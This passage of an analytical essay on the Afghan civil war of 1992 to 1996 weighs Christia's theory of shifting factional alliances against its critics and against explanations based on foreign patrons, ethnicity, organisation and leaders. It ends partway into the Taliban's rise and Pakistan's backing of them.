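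Now suppose B gains in the fighting, rising to 40 while A falls to 30. C's share of the old alliance drops to two sevenths, and B becomes strong enough to crush C and D together. B's success therefore drives C and D to join A, because in that alliance C's share returns to a third and C and D together are as strong as A.

Suppose instead that A has 60, B has 20, and C and D have 10 each. The other three can't reach 50 even together, and in Christia's account they all join A.

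C is only relatively safe beside B and D, however. Once A is beaten, B can offer D a better deal, and the two of them have 40 against C's 20. C then faces the same problem that drove it away from A, though on a smaller scale. It has gained one more possible ally, but there is still nobody who can enforce the bargain.

### When strength does not guarantee victory

The example assumes that an alliance with more than half the total strength is certain to win. Suppose instead that an alliance's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. If B allies with A, it has a 70 per cent chance of getting three sevenths of the gains. If it allies with C and D, it has a 60 per cent chance of getting half. Both prospects are worth 30 per cent of the prize, which is what B could expect if it fought alone. Every other faction can also expect the same gain in any alliance as it could alone. Small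 alliances then have no advantage over large ones, and factions must choose their allies on some other basis.

Steinwand and Metternich, in *Who Joins and Who Fights?* (2017), assume that allies are more effective together than apart, for instance because they can open a second front. In their model, four actors, one of them the government, each name the alliance they want. An alliance forms only if every member names exactly that alliance. Its chance of winning is its combined strength, raised to a power greater than one, divided by the sum of the same quantity for every camp. Its members split the gains either equally, as if they could sign a binding contract, or in proportion to strength, as if they would fight over the gains afterwards.

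The second rule is closer to the situation in Kabul. With four equally strong actors, all 15 ways of grouping them are stable, meaning that no single actor gains by changing its choice. As power becomes more concentrated, fewer groupings are stable. With strengths of 40, 36, 12 and 12, six are stable, and in several of them a weak actor joins a much stronger one. The weak actor expects to fight its partner later, but it also expects to end up with a share that matches its strength. In Christia's account, the weak partner expects to lose far more than that. Whether a weak faction should fear a strong ally therefore depends largely on whether losing the later war between them means a smaller share or destruction.

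The two accounts also disagree about an actor with more than half the total strength. In Steinwand and Metternich's model, this actor fights alone if all pairs of actors work together equally well, and the others either fight alone too or combine against it. It may take a partner if the two work together unusually well. With strengths of 60, 20, 10 and 10 and an exponent of 1.3 for every alliance, the strongest actor has about a 70 per cent chance of winning without allies. Adding the actor with 20 raises this to about 88 per cent but leaves the strongest actor only three quarters of the gains, so its expected share falls to 66 per cent and it prefers to fight alone.

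This weakens the last step of the worked example, in which everyone joins A. Weak factions can join a dominant one only if it accepts them. The model leaves out the losses from fighting, which give a dominant faction a good reason to accept commanders who defect, since it then has fewer to defeat. The Taliban took in many such commanders. Bandwagoning seems to require both a victory that looks nearly certain and a winner who finds it easier to absorb opponents than to fight them.

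The argument was tested on African civil wars between 1989 and 2010. Formal rebel alliances were rare, so the study counted rebel groups as a coalition in any month when they fought the same government but not each other. It estimated each group's strength from the size of the area where it was active. Across 120 possible coalitions, very evenly matched groups spent over two and a half months more per year in coalition than quite unequal ones. This supports the idea that rebels prefer partners they can match. But two groups that leave each other alone are not necessarily cooperating, and a small force can roam over a large area. All these groups also still had a government to fight, as the mujahideen did before April 1992.

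Two older models that Steinwand and Metternich discuss come closer to the situation after the victory. In Tan and Wang's model, members of a winning alliance can turn on each other, and the actors balance and tend to form no more than two camps. Esteban and Sákovics found that no two players would ever pool their forces. The difference may depend on whether allies are worth more together than apart. Kabul usually had two main camps, but in 1992 Ittehad and Wahdat also fought a separate war that cut across them.

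### The price of prolonging the war

The online forum H-Diplo/ISSF published three reviews of Christia's book, with her reply, in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues, 2013). The contributors all think highly of her fieldwork. Costantino Pischedda, then a doctoral candidate at Columbia University, makes the most searching criticism of her theory.

Pischedda points out that the idea of a minimum winning coalition comes from the study of elections, where a majority wins as soon as the votes are counted. In a civil war, a stronger alliance has to turn its advantage into victory, which takes longer if the advantage is small. Meanwhile its members lose men and money, and an ally may leave or a patron may stop paying. The closer an alliance is to the minimum, the smaller the shock that can undo it. In the worked example, B, C and D stop being a winning alliance as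 soon as D leaves. An alliance of A, B and C would have 90 and could lose either B or C and still be a winning alliance. Pischedda concludes that factions will choose the smallest winning alliance only if they care about the spoils and about betrayal, and ignore the losses of a long war and the risk of defeat.

Christia replied that she takes these harms into account and weighs them against the danger of winning as the weaker partner. She argues that winning, for a faction, includes surviving as an independent force, so a longer war can be the better choice if a stronger ally might destroy the faction after victory.

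The reply is sound, but it makes the theory depend on how likely that destruction is. The record in Kabul is mixed. Massoud did try to destroy Wahdat's leadership in February 1993, after Wahdat had gone over to Hekmatyar. But Harakat-e Islami and Ittehad, both much weaker than Massoud, stayed with him through 1993 and 1994 and survived as factions. Christia could answer that Massoud was never close enough to winning in those years for his allies to worry, but that would make it harder to explain why Wahdat and Dostum left.

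Factions could also lose a great deal by switching sides. Dostum lost his strongholds in Kabul within six months of doing so, and Wahdat lost its headquarters within weeks of joining the battle beside Hekmatyar. Their leaders may have misjudged the odds and expected quick victories. But the theory that factions respond to relative power holds only if they can judge it.

### Three Afghan switches

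For a change of sides to fit Christia's theory, the faction that left should have been the weaker partner in an alliance that was growing stronger. Its new alliance should also have been able to win, but only if it kept all its members. Christia measured strength in Afghanistan mainly by territory.

Wahdat's break with Massoud in the winter of 1992–93 partly fits this argument. Wahdat was clearly the weaker partner, and Hekmatyar, whom it joined, had been driven out of the city centre and had no major ally. Rabbani had overstayed his term, and the government was trying to extend its control over Kabul. A weak ally could reasonably conclude that it would soon be the next target. But the front lines had hardly moved since the spring, so no recent gain in territory set off the break, and the new alliance was not strong enough to win.

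The quarrel also began before the switch. Human Rights Watch records that Wahdat attacked Jamiat in July 1992, while the two were still allies in name. According to Dorronsoro, it was Massoud who ended the alliance, in favour of Ittehad. The theory could still explain this, since a strong faction might replace one partner with a smaller one that would demand less. But if the theory fits whether the weak partner leaves or the strong one drops it, this switch is weak evidence for it.

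Dostum's turn against Massoud in January 1994 is harder to interpret. The government had lost ground in Kabul the previous spring and gained little since, so Dostum appears to have left a weakening alliance. But elsewhere Massoud and the Herat commander of his party, Jamiat, had both been gaining ground, so Dostum could have been balancing against Jamiat's growing power nationally.

The two men were also rivals in the north, where Dostum's forces intermittently attacked a Massoud-backed local council around Kunduz, according to Rubin's *Afghanistan: The Forgotten Crisis* (1996). Neither of the accords gave Dostum a place in the government. His motives fit Christia's first premise well, since he had little prospect of a large share if Massoud won. The timing fits less well, because a rumoured shortage of money explains it at least as well.

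The clearest case came in May 1997, during the Taliban's offensive in the north. Abdul Malik Pahlawan, an Uzbek leader in the Northern Alliance, the coalition defending the region, made a power-sharing deal with the Taliban and let them into Mazar-i-Sharif. According to MIT News' *How civil wars evolve*, he changed his mind two days later, when he realised that his group would get less power than he had hoped. He joined two other ethnic groups in the area, and together they drove the Taliban out in a bloody battle.

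Malik joined the strongest side, found that he could not hold it to its terms, and went back to balancing while he still had an army. Christia would predict all of this except his initial trust in the Taliban's promise. Her reasoning implies that a commander in his position should have seen the danger before he opened the city.

These cases support another of Pischedda's criticisms, that it is often hard to tell whether an alliance was a minimum winning coalition. He writes that in Christia's case studies a weak member usually leaves as its coalition grows, but that she does not clearly show that the old ally had become stronger than the new one, or that no smaller alliance could have won. In 1994 Dostum, Hekmatyar and Wahdat looked much stronger together than they needed to be, and they still failed to take Kabul. Christia granted that nobody can measure a minimum winning coalition definitively,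 and pointed to the figures on relative power throughout her book. Figures based on territory are least useful in Kabul, where a faction with rockets could do great damage without holding much ground.

### Bosnia and the 53 wars

Christia built her theory on the Afghan war of 1992 to 1998 and the Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995. She then tested it on the Afghan war of 1978 to 1989 and the fighting in Bosnia during the Second World War. She also found the same logic on a smaller scale, among individual Afghan commanders and Bosnian municipalities.

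In the Bosnian war of the 1990s, Bosnian Muslims and Croats began as allies against the Serbs, the strongest of the three main sides, as balancing would suggest. But in 1993 and 1994 Muslims and Croats fought each other, although the Serbs were by then stronger than at the start. Pischedda regards this as a plain failure of the theory. Christia argues that the important balances had become regional, and that within eastern Bosnia, central Bosnia and Herzegovina the factions did ally against the strongest. Pischedda objects that she does not say when the regional balance should replace the national one. He attributes the renewed alliance of 1994 to heavy American pressure.

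In her reply, Christia argued that regional leaders become more important when their side is weak. She accepted that the question needs more research, but insisted that power, not identity, drove the alliances at both the national and regional levels. She is probably right about Bosnia, but a researcher who can choose after the event whether to measure power nationally or regionally will nearly always find a balance of power that fits the theory. Dostum's switch raises the same problem, since Massoud was stagnating in the capital while his party was growing outside it.

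Christia's widest test covers 53 civil wars with several parties, each of which caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. Her figures show how ordinary the Afghan pattern was in some respects:

| Measure | Result in 53 multiparty civil wars |
|---|---|
| Wars with at least one change of alliance | 45 (85 per cent) |
| Wars with three or more changes | 27 (51 per cent) |
| Average changes of alliance per year | 0.33, or 0.25 if longer wars count for more |
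| Average share of the original factions that split or had an internal takeover | 46 per cent, or 48 per cent if wars with more factions count for more |
| Wars in which no faction suffered either | 6 (11 per cent) |

A rate of 0.33 means one change every three years. Wahdat, Dostum and Ittehad all changed camps or partners in Kabul in less than two years, so Afghanistan was an extreme case even among wars of this kind. The rate falls when longer wars are given more weight, because alliances shifted more often in the shorter wars.

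These averages are good evidence against the view that language, religion or ethnicity fixes a faction's allies, because those traits hardly change during a war but the alliances did. They do not show that relative power caused the changes, since funding from patrons and relations between leaders can also change within months. The more specific test is Christia's prediction that alliances shift more often when power is evenly divided than when one side, usually the government, is far ahead. In the roundtable, she said her data support this prediction.

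The choice of wars raises a smaller doubt. Zachariah Mampilly, a political scientist at Vassar College, was surprised that the sample leaves out the twenty-year war between the Sudanese government and southern rebels, whose alliances were notoriously unstable. Including it would probably have supported Christia's argument, since Mampilly agrees that power had a lot to do with the splits there.

### Whether the fighters follow

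Christia presents her theory as a rival to explanations based on identity. She argues that leaders choose their allies for reasons of power, then find a shared trait to justify the choice to their followers. The alliance between Hekmatyar, a Sunni Pashtun, and the Shia Hazaras of Wahdat is an obvious example.

Mampilly and the third reviewer, Paul Staniland of the University of Chicago, answer that hardly any scholar believes that identity dictates alliances. Staniland searched Christia's review of earlier work and found almost nobody who claimed this. In reply, Christia named several authors, including Barry Posen, Chaim Kaufmann and Staniland himself, who in her reading treat ethnic groups as fairly solid blocs and cooperation between them as difficult. Scholars have made that claim, but it is weaker than the one she attacks. The dispute bears more on whether her book's argument is new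 than on whether it is correct.

Mampilly's other, stronger objection is that Christia overstates how much leaders control what their fighters will accept. In Sri Lanka in 2004, Karuna, the eastern commander of the separatist Tamil Tigers, broke with the movement and sided with the government. Many eastern Tamils stayed loyal to the Tigers, and they and Karuna's supporters killed each other in large numbers. Southern Sudanese commanders who made deals with the government in Khartoum also lost many of their men.

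If fighters can refuse to follow their leader, he may not bring his faction's full strength with him when he changes sides. In the second half of the worked example, C and D join A to form an alliance of 60. If half of C's men go home, the alliance has only 50 and can no longer win. Something similar happened to Wahdat in March 1995, when some of Mazari's men went over to Massoud because Mazari had turned to the Taliban.

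Christia replied that some fighters' anger does not invalidate a theory about when leaders change alliances. She added that the Tamil split fits her account of how factions break up, because the eastern Tamils had suffered heavier losses than the northerners. Both points are fair, but neither establishes how much strength a leader loses by switching sides. A leader who expects to lose a third of his army will need a much stronger reason to switch than one whose men will follow him to any side.

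Staniland also asks why some factions never ally, even when power gives them a reason to. His examples include Massoud, who kept resisting the Taliban while others joined them or fled, and the Yugoslav communists, who never sided with the fascist Ustashe during the Second World War. The mujahideen parties that refused to back General Tanai's 1990 coup because they considered him a war criminal also fit this pattern, as do Ittehad and Wahdat from 1992 to 1995. Most pairs of factions in Kabul were allies at some point, but these two fought each other in every phase, so Christia overstates the case in writing that no alliance seems to be impossible in a war with several parties.

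### Rebels who fight before they have won

Christia's theory is weakest for wars in which the government is far stronger than all the rebels combined. Under the theory, rebels in such wars should need each other too much to fight each other, but Pischedda lists several cases in which they did. In 1956 France had 400,000 troops in Algeria and the National Liberation Front had at most 20,000 regulars, yet between 1955 and 1957 the Front fought and destroyed a rival independence movement. The Tamil Tigers wiped out most of the other Tamil groups in 1986, while at war with the Sri Lankan army.

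Christia answered that her predictions are about probabilities, so a list of exceptions cannot refute them. She expects fewer changes of alliance when a government is dominant, and says her data show this. Pischedda had conceded that his cases were not a random sample, but thought there were enough of them to call for a second theory, which he sketched in his review. He argued that rebel groups often want to be the only ones on their side, because a single organisation fights more efficiently, has no rival that might betray it, and keeps all the gains. The temptation is greatest when two groups draw on the same people, because the winner can take over the loser's recruits and supporters.

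In a later book, Pischedda develops this into an account of rebel groups that share an ethnicity. Each wants to control the same population and knows that it could easily absorb the other's resources and then fight the government with better odds. Each also fears that the other will do the same to it. They usually leave each other alone while the government is a serious threat, but when that threat recedes, one of them may see a window of opportunity and try to eliminate its rivals.

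The war among the Shia parties in the Hazarajat fits this argument closely, since it followed the Kabul government's loss of the region. It began much too early for Najibullah's fall to have caused it, and too little was at stake in Kabul for the parties to have been fighting over shares in a future government. In Kunar, too, resistance groups fought each other after government troops left.

Pischedda's account explains less about Kabul itself. Ittehad could not hope to take over Wahdat's Hazara recruits, whose religion it regarded as heresy, and Hekmatyar and Massoud also recruited mainly from different ethnic groups. But the collapse of the government and its army still removed a deterrent to fighting in the capital. Until April 1992, a faction that attacked its neighbour risked giving Najibullah's army an opening.

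## Other explanations: foreign patrons, ethnicity, organisation and leaders

Relative power cannot explain everything about the war in Kabul. Christia's theory begins with several factions, none of them dominant, and doesn't explain how Afghanistan came to have them. It also fits badly with the fact that Ittehad and Wahdat never allied with each other. Writers on the war have offered four other explanations: foreign states kept the factions armed, ethnic and religious groups were fighting over their rank in the country, parties built for guerrilla war could not take over a state, and a few leaders refused to share power.

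### Foreign patrons

If rivalry among patrons caused the war, factions with different patrons should have fought each other, while those with the same patron should mostly have kept the peace. A faction that lost its patron should have settled or collapsed.

Foreign patrons helped decide which factions existed in 1992. According to Rubin's 1996 history, aid to the mujahideen from all sources exceeded a billion dollars a year between 1986 and 1989. Secular nationalist parties found no foreign backer and died out. Arab donors paid the full cost of transporting weapons for the Islamist parties but only 15 per cent for the traditionalist ones, which therefore could not afford to keep fronts north of the Hindu Kush mountains. Rubin argues that the aid created new leaders without making any of them dominant.

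Having several patrons also made Hekmatyar less dependent on any one of them. In the autumn of 1989 the American government secretly decided to stop giving him weapons bought with its money. Rubin writes that this made little difference, because the Saudi government saw his party as the strongest Sunni counterweight to Iran and made up the shortfall. The American government may not have carried out the decision, since Human Rights Watch reports that most American aid was still going through Hekmatyar in 1991.

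After April 1992 the United States had little interest in the war, and most foreign support came from countries in the region. The table combines Rubin's two accounts with Human Rights Watch's.

| Faction | Foreign support after April 1992 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Jamiat-e Islami (Rabbani and Massoud) | Saudi money and fuel; new banknotes printed in Russia under a commercial contract | Saudi money apparently ended in 1993; Iranian and Russian aid rose sharply after the Taliban took Herat in September 1995 |
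| Hezb-e Islami (Hekmatyar) | Help from the ISI with recruits and weapons in 1992; Arab and Pakistani Islamic groups | The Pakistani government began to turn away from him in 1994 |
| Dostum's militia | Uzbekistan and Russia | By about 1996 Uzbekistan's president no longer had the same reasons to want Massoud weakened |
| Hezb-e Wahdat | Iran, including agents in Kabul | Iran had almost stopped aiding Afghan factions by 1995, then resumed in order to oppose the Taliban |
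| Ittehad-e Islami (Sayyaf) | Saudi agents, either official or private | No clear record |

Amnesty lists eight countries that were reportedly still supplying weapons in 1995: India, Iran, Libya, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The evidence for much of this foreign support is weak. Rubin admitted that he had no conclusive proof that the ISI helped Hekmatyar in 1992, only accounts from interviews with Afghans and Pakistanis that were consistent with the ISI's earlier behaviour.

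Foreign patrons explain the timing of one major switch, Dostum's alliance with Hekmatyar in January 1994, better than the balance of power in Kabul does. Dostum and Massoud backed opposite sides in the civil war in neighbouring Tajikistan. Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, supported the forces that had seized the Tajik capital, while Massoud sheltered the Islamist guerrillas they had driven out. The guerrillas' main political centre in Afghanistan was Kunduz, which Dostum attacked repeatedly in late 1993 and early 1994. Rubin believes that Karimov encouraged both these attacks and the alliance with Hekmatyar. If he is right, events in Tajikistan helped start the worst fighting of the war in Kabul.

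Hekmatyar's fall comes closest to showing what happened when a faction lost its patron. Benazir Bhutto, who became Pakistan's prime minister in October 1993, probably found the plans for the January 1994 attack well advanced and let them go ahead. When the attack failed, her interior minister began looking for an alternative to Hekmatyar. Rubin takes the speed of Hekmatyar's collapse a year later as a sign of how much he had depended on foreign aid. But Hekmatyar still had plenty of weapons when he fled, and the effect of losing Pakistani support is hard to separate from the effect of the Taliban's arrival.

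The factions could also have fought for a long time without new aid. Human Rights Watch cites an estimate that by 1992 Afghanistan had more light weapons than India and Pakistan combined. According to Amnesty, one depot near Kandahar, reportedly built by the ISI, held some 15,000 truckloads of ammunition in early 1993. Massoud's organisation reportedly held the depot first, Hekmatyar's men took it in 1993, and the Taliban probably had it by late 1994. The factions also earned money from customs, local taxes, smuggling and opium. Patrons prolonged the war and sometimes redirected it, but it would probably have continued for several years even if all foreign supplies had been cut off in April 1992.

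### Shared patrons and rebel alliances

Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran supported different factions in Kabul. Popovic (2017), in *Inter-Rebel Alliances in the Shadow of Foreign Sponsors*, tested whether rebels are more likely to cooperate when they share a patron. His data cover 165 pairs of rebel groups active in the same territory and year between 1975 and 2009, with 985 yearly observations. He counted a pair as allied in any year when the two groups shared resources or coordinated attacks. The last column gives his model's estimate for a typical conflict, with other factors held constant.

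| Foreign support | Observations | Allied | Share allied | Estimated probability of alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 697 | 90 | 13 per cent | Under 10 per cent |
| One group only | 122 | 26 | 21 per cent | 15 to 18 per cent |
| Both, from different states | 19 | 5 | 26 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Both, from the same state | 147 | 85 | 58 per cent | 50 per cent |

Only the effect of a shared patron is statistically clear. Popovic argues that a state with one client depends on that client, while a state with two can threaten to move its money from one to the other. He cites the memoir of Mohammad Yousaf, an ISI officer who ran arms deliveries to the seven Peshawar parties. The ISI gave each party a rough percentage of the supplies. If a party's warehouse stayed full for months, the officers concluded it was not fighting hard enough, and it could not get a larger share.

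The finding is useful but hard to apply to Kabul. Only 19 observations involve two groups with different patrons, the usual situation there, and they do not show that separate patrons make rebels less likely to cooperate than no patrons. States may also prefer to support groups that already work together, in which case the alliance would come before the shared patron. Popovic's data also cover rebels fighting a government, whereas the mujahideen had already overthrown theirs.

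Afghanistan's history with shared patrons is mixed. Jamiat and Hezb-e Islami both received weapons through Pakistan in the 1980s and belonged to the same alliance, yet they were killing each other's commanders by 1989. Popovic allows for this, since a patron may set its clients against each other to keep control of them. According to Rubin, for example, the ISI repeatedly deepened rifts among the mujahideen around Kandahar to force them to attack the city. Iran had more success in January 1996, when it was aiding Rabbani's government heavily and announced that it had reunited the two halves of Wahdat and reconciled them with him. But by then the Taliban threatened all of them, which gave them another reason to cooperate.

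Popovic's study also supports Christia, finding that groups of similar strength were more likely to ally, although the size of the effect is very uncertain. The model based on patrons scored 0.87 at telling allied pairs from the rest, and the model based on relative strength scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference is so small that there is little reason to treat the two explanations as alternatives.

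### Ethnicity and sect

Pashtun dynasties had ruled Afghanistan since 1747, apart from nine months under a Tajik in 1929, and Najibullah was also a Pashtun. In April 1992 an alliance of mainly Tajik, Uzbek and Hazara forces took Kabul. According to Christia's summary in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, the political scientist Roger Petersen has argued that ethnic identities harden when a war begins, and that people choose their targets out of emotions rooted in the ranking of ethnic groups. If so, Pashtuns should have fought to regain their position, the other groups should have fought to stop them, and the two sides should have stayed much the same throughout the war.

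The events of April 1992 fit the ethnic explanation well. The war had changed both the population and the balance of arms. Pashtuns had made up 40 to 45 per cent of Afghans, but they were the great majority of the five to six million refugees abroad, so Persian speakers were probably the largest group left in the country. Hazaras, whom an Afghan ruler had conquered and enslaved a century earlier, now had their own army. In 1991 Jamiat and Wahdat had both signed an Iranian-sponsored agreement on cultural cooperation among Persian speakers. When Najibullah's government broke up, most of its officers joined the faction that shared their ethnicity.

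Then the pattern broke down. By early 1993 Wahdat was fighting beside Hekmatyar, and a year later Dostum was too, while Sayyaf, a Pashtun, supported Massoud. In a winter 1993 article, Rubin described the rivalry between Jamiat and Hezb-e Islami as turning into a battle between Pashtuns and non-Pashtuns. Three years later, after watching the alliances change, he concluded that power was the fundamental cause of the conflict.

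The Pashtun tribes fit the ethnic explanation even less well. They had the most to gain from restoring Pashtun rule, but they hardly took part in the struggle for Kabul, and Hekmatyar never won over their main councils. Rubin describes the Pashtuns of the east and south-west as more interested in local autonomy and growing opium. Hekmatyar recruited instead from refugee camps and the remains of the old army.

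Civilians did not sort themselves by ethnicity either. By January 1995, about 500,000 people had fled Kabul for the Jalalabad area. Most were Tajiks, and the local authorities in this mainly Pashtun province took them in. Those who fled complained of abuses by every group in Kabul, including the Tajik ones. In the north, Kunduz kept its mixed population of Tajiks, Pashtuns and Uzbeks even though it changed hands several times.

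The main exception was the fighting between Sunni and Shia militias in west Kabul, which emptied some neighbourhoods of one group or the other. Rubin explains the difference by comparing Afghanistan with the Balkans, where ethnic and religious divisions coincide and reinforce each other. Most of Afghanistan's ethnic groups share a religion that preaches the unity of all believers, so leaders have trouble turning ethnic resentment into a principle. The strictly Sunni Ittehad did not have that trouble with the Shia Wahdat, because sect also divided them.

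Religion alone does not explain even the feud between Wahdat and Ittehad, the longest in Kabul after that of Massoud and Hekmatyar. Harakat-e Islami was also Shia, but it was on the same side as Ittehad from 1993. Unlike Harakat, Wahdat held districts that Ittehad wanted. Wahdat also had Iran's backing, while Ittehad had Saudi help. The feud therefore had religious, territorial and foreign causes, and the record does not show how much each contributed.

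Ethnicity and sect explain which civilians the gunmen seized at checkpoints, and much about which factions officers joined in April 1992. They explain much less well why the war continued after the ethnic camps had dissolved.

### Parties built for guerrilla war

Abdulkader Sinno gives an organisational explanation of Afghanistan's wars in *Organizations at War in Afghanistan and Beyond* (2008). He argues that centralised organisations generally fight more effectively, but that loosely organised ones are harder to destroy when they have no safe territory of their own. A guerrilla party with hundreds of independent commanders can survive the loss of any one of them, but it is poorly suited to taking a capital and governing from it, because its leader cannot order those commanders to move troops, hand over taxes or stop looting.

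If this was the main problem, the mujahideen should have failed to govern even where they were not fighting each other for the country's highest offices. They did fail at Khost, a garrison town near the Pakistani border, in March 1991. The ISI put all its resources into the attack, including many advisers on the ground, but the tribal fighters who captured the town pillaged it instead of setting up a government. Rubin describes the resistance as loose networks held together by patronage, in which loyalties changed with the amount of money available.

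The state they inherited was also unusually hard to run. Rubin (2002), in *The Fragmentation of Afghanistan*, argues that scarce resources, little water and distant settlements make the country hard both to rule and to conquer. Its rulers had usually relied on foreign money to make up for this. King Amanullah gave up the British subsidy when he declared independence in 1919, and he found no other source of revenue or arms. He could not defend himself when tribes and religious movements rose against him in 1928. In the decade from 1958, foreign money directly funded more than 40 per cent of state spending. Whoever won in 1992 would have had to build an army and an administration without such an income.

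Organisation explains less about why the factions fought. Hekmatyar, with the largest mobile Pashtun force, and Massoud, with a reported 5,000 mobile fighters by 1992, were far better organised than most mujahideen, and they did much of the fighting. The loose coalition that governed Jalalabad was more peaceful than either. A force of 5,000 could hold ministries and win street battles but could hardly occupy a country, so the weakness of even the best-organised factions helps explain why nobody won.

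In the roundtable, Staniland makes the related point that Pakistani support failed to bring Hekmatyar to power but later succeeded with the Taliban, so the result must have depended partly on how well each organisation could use that support. This also limits the argument about patrons, because organisations differ in how well they turn money and weapons into military strength.

### Hekmatyar and Massoud

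Ewans, a historian of Afghanistan, puts much of the blame on character. He writes that personal animosities and ambitions, along with tribal, ethnic and religious hostility, divided the mujahideen, who might have been expected to have the sense to cooperate in rebuilding the country. If leaders were the main cause, the war should have centred on a few men and eased once one of them was gone.

Hekmatyar's record supports this better than anyone else's. He went on fighting both times he obtained the premiership, and he did not attend when the cabinet met in 1993. Human Rights Watch thinks he bombarded Kabul in August 1992 to force the government into a political deal, because he probably had too few troops to take the city. He was apparently willing to kill around 2,000 people to improve his terms, and probably not every leader in his position would have done the same.

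Massoud also contributed to the conflict. According to Rubin, when mediators arranged a ceasefire at the end of August 1992, Massoud would have preferred to keep fighting and use the air force to wipe out Hekmatyar's army. Rubin also blames Massoud and Rabbani's unwillingness to share power for driving Wahdat and then Dostum into opposition. Massoud kept control of the army even after he resigned as defence minister in 1993, so Hekmatyar had some reason to doubt that the office of prime minister would carry much power.

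The feud between Massoud and Hekmatyar made the problem of trust much worse. After the Farkhar ambush of 1989, Massoud would have found it difficult to let Hekmatyar's troops into Kabul under any agreement, and Hekmatyar could not expect mercy from an army under Massoud. Two leaders with no such history might have taken more risks for peace.

Still, the war in west Kabul began without either man's help, and the fighting continued after Hekmatyar fled in February 1995, with Massoud attacking Wahdat within weeks. Removing Hekmatyar in 1992 would probably have saved many of the people his rockets killed in the first year, but it would not have settled how Massoud, Dostum, Sayyaf and Mazari were to share the capital.

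### Which explanations compete with relative power

The explanations based on patrons and organisation mostly account for the conditions under which Christia's argument applies. Patrons armed several factions without making one dominant, and kept some of them going when they were losing. The parties' loose structure and the collapse of the old army left no one able to enforce an agreement. Neither explanation conflicts with the claim that weak partners feared strong ones. The patron explanation competes with that claim only over particular decisions, such as Dostum's in January 1994, when Karimov's wishes and the balance of power may both have mattered.

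Ethnicity is a rival to the explanation based on relative power, because it implies that a faction's natural allies stay the same. The alliances of 1993 and 1994 are strong evidence against it, except in the case of Ittehad and Wahdat, which it explains better than relative power does. The explanation based on leaders is also a rival. If Hekmatyar would have rejected any arrangement that did not put him in charge, no guarantee of his safety could have satisfied him, and the commitment problem was irrelevant. His refusal to take up the premiership is consistent with this, but also with the opposite reading, that he stayed at Charasyab because he did not trust the men who held Kabul. The record does not show which is true.

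### What a settlement in 1992 would have needed

Different wording in the Peshawar Accord would not have been enough. The Islamabad Accord of 1993 corrected several of its faults, and Amnesty describes Pakistan, Iran and Saudi Arabia as guarantors of the later accord, but none of them sent troops to enforce it. The most important change would have been a neutral force in Kabul before Najibullah left. Gorbachev had proposed a UN peacekeeping force in December 1988, but neither the American government nor the UN Secretariat seriously considered it, and the mujahideen regarded it as a trick to protect the communists. With such a force at the airport and the ministries, Massoud would have had less reason to rush into Kabul to stop Hekmatyar.

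The old army would also have had to survive the change of government. Rubin stresses that an interim government needs soldiers, police and officials who keep obeying lawful orders when the leadership changes. In 1992 the army broke up before Najibullah's replacements were due to arrive. Foreign governments could have kept paying the troops until the handover, on condition that they obeyed the new authorities. Even that might have failed, because officers had been looking for allies among the mujahideen for years. Rabbani seems to have learned from Najibullah's mistake. When the UN envoy Mahmoud Mestiri later proposed that he hand over power to a neutral council, Rabbani avoided saying clearly that he would.

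Afghanistan's neighbours would have had to stop backing separate factions and preferably send their money through one government. Popovic's results give some reason to think this would have helped, but Pakistan's record as a shared patron gives reason to doubt it.

A settlement could also have made Kabul less worth fighting for. Rubin points out that before the modern state system, the Uzbek, Pashtun, Tajik and Hazara commanders might each have founded an emirate. But foreign governments recognised only one Afghanistan, and its neighbours, Pakistan most aggressively, told the commanders they would not accept a formal division. Whoever held Kabul therefore had a claim to the whole country. An agreement that let the regions keep their own troops and revenues, and kept every faction's army out of the capital, would have been closer to what already worked in much of the country. It would have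 needed the consent of Dostum and Wahdat, which the leaders in Peshawar hardly sought.

Ordinary Afghans were not the obstacle to peace. Thousands came to the public meetings Mestiri held across the country and among the exiles, and they submitted hundreds of peace proposals. But his mission had no troops or money behind it, and he was soon mediating among the same armed leaders. The end of the Cold War had removed the American and Russian governments' reasons for fighting over Afghanistan and most of their reasons for paying to rebuild it.

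## How the Taliban defeated the divided victors

The Taliban, who ended the stalemate among these leaders, came from Kandahar, the main city of the south, where none of the leaders was in charge. Rival mujahideen commanders had divided the city and its roads among themselves, and by 1994 their men were stopping travellers at dozens of checkpoints. *Background information on the Taliban movement*, a digest of press reports that Canadian refugee researchers compiled in 1995, describes daily extortion, robbery and rape at these checkpoints.

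Mohammad Omar, a religious scholar who had fought with the mujahideen, gathered 30 to 50 religious students ("taliban") in a nearby village. In July 1994 a Kandahar commander allegedly raped and killed three women. Omar's group executed the commander, and the commander's men gave up their weapons. In September about 100 Taliban attacked a checkpoint whose commander had refused to leave, and in October they took 25 to 30 more checkpoints. By early November they had some 2,500 men. They freed a hijacked Pakistani lorry convoy bound for Turkmenistan and, on 5 November, took Kandahar after four days of fighting that killed about 50 people. They also captured a large arms depot at Spin Boldak, on the Pakistani border, though accounts date its capture anywhere from September to November.

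According to Human Rights Watch's *Pakistan's Support of the Taliban*, the trucking cartels of Quetta and Chaman, in Pakistan, quickly backed the Taliban, who promised to clear rival commanders off the trade routes. Duties on the cartels' lorries became the Taliban's largest official source of income. The World Bank later estimated that the Taliban made $75 million in 1997 from taxing the smuggling trade with Pakistan.

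As they spread out from Kandahar, the Taliban usually sent religious envoys ahead to tell each commander to disarm and remove his roadblocks. Most obeyed, sometimes for money. The provinces of Uruzgan and Zabul surrendered with almost no fighting. Some commanders offered the Taliban cash, vehicles and weapons to get rid of rival mujahideen, so part of the movement's early equipment came from the mujahideen themselves. By February 1995 the Taliban reportedly had 25,000 men, more than 200 captured tanks and a dozen jet fighters. Their recruits included thousands of students from religious schools in Pakistan, former communist soldiers and supporters of the former king.

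The Taliban said they would disarm every faction, form a government from representatives of the provinces instead of the parties, and take charge of security in Kabul. Control of security would have made them the only armed force in the capital. In Kandahar they ended most of the looting and banditry. They also barred girls from school and women from working outside the home.

### What Pakistan provided

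Bhutto was moving away from Hekmatyar and wanted an open road to Central Asia. Her interior minister, Naseerullah Babar, became the Taliban's main supporter in the cabinet. The army and the ISI wanted a friendly Afghanistan so they could concentrate their forces against India. In public, Pakistani officials claimed to be neutral, and Taliban leaders denied receiving any foreign aid.

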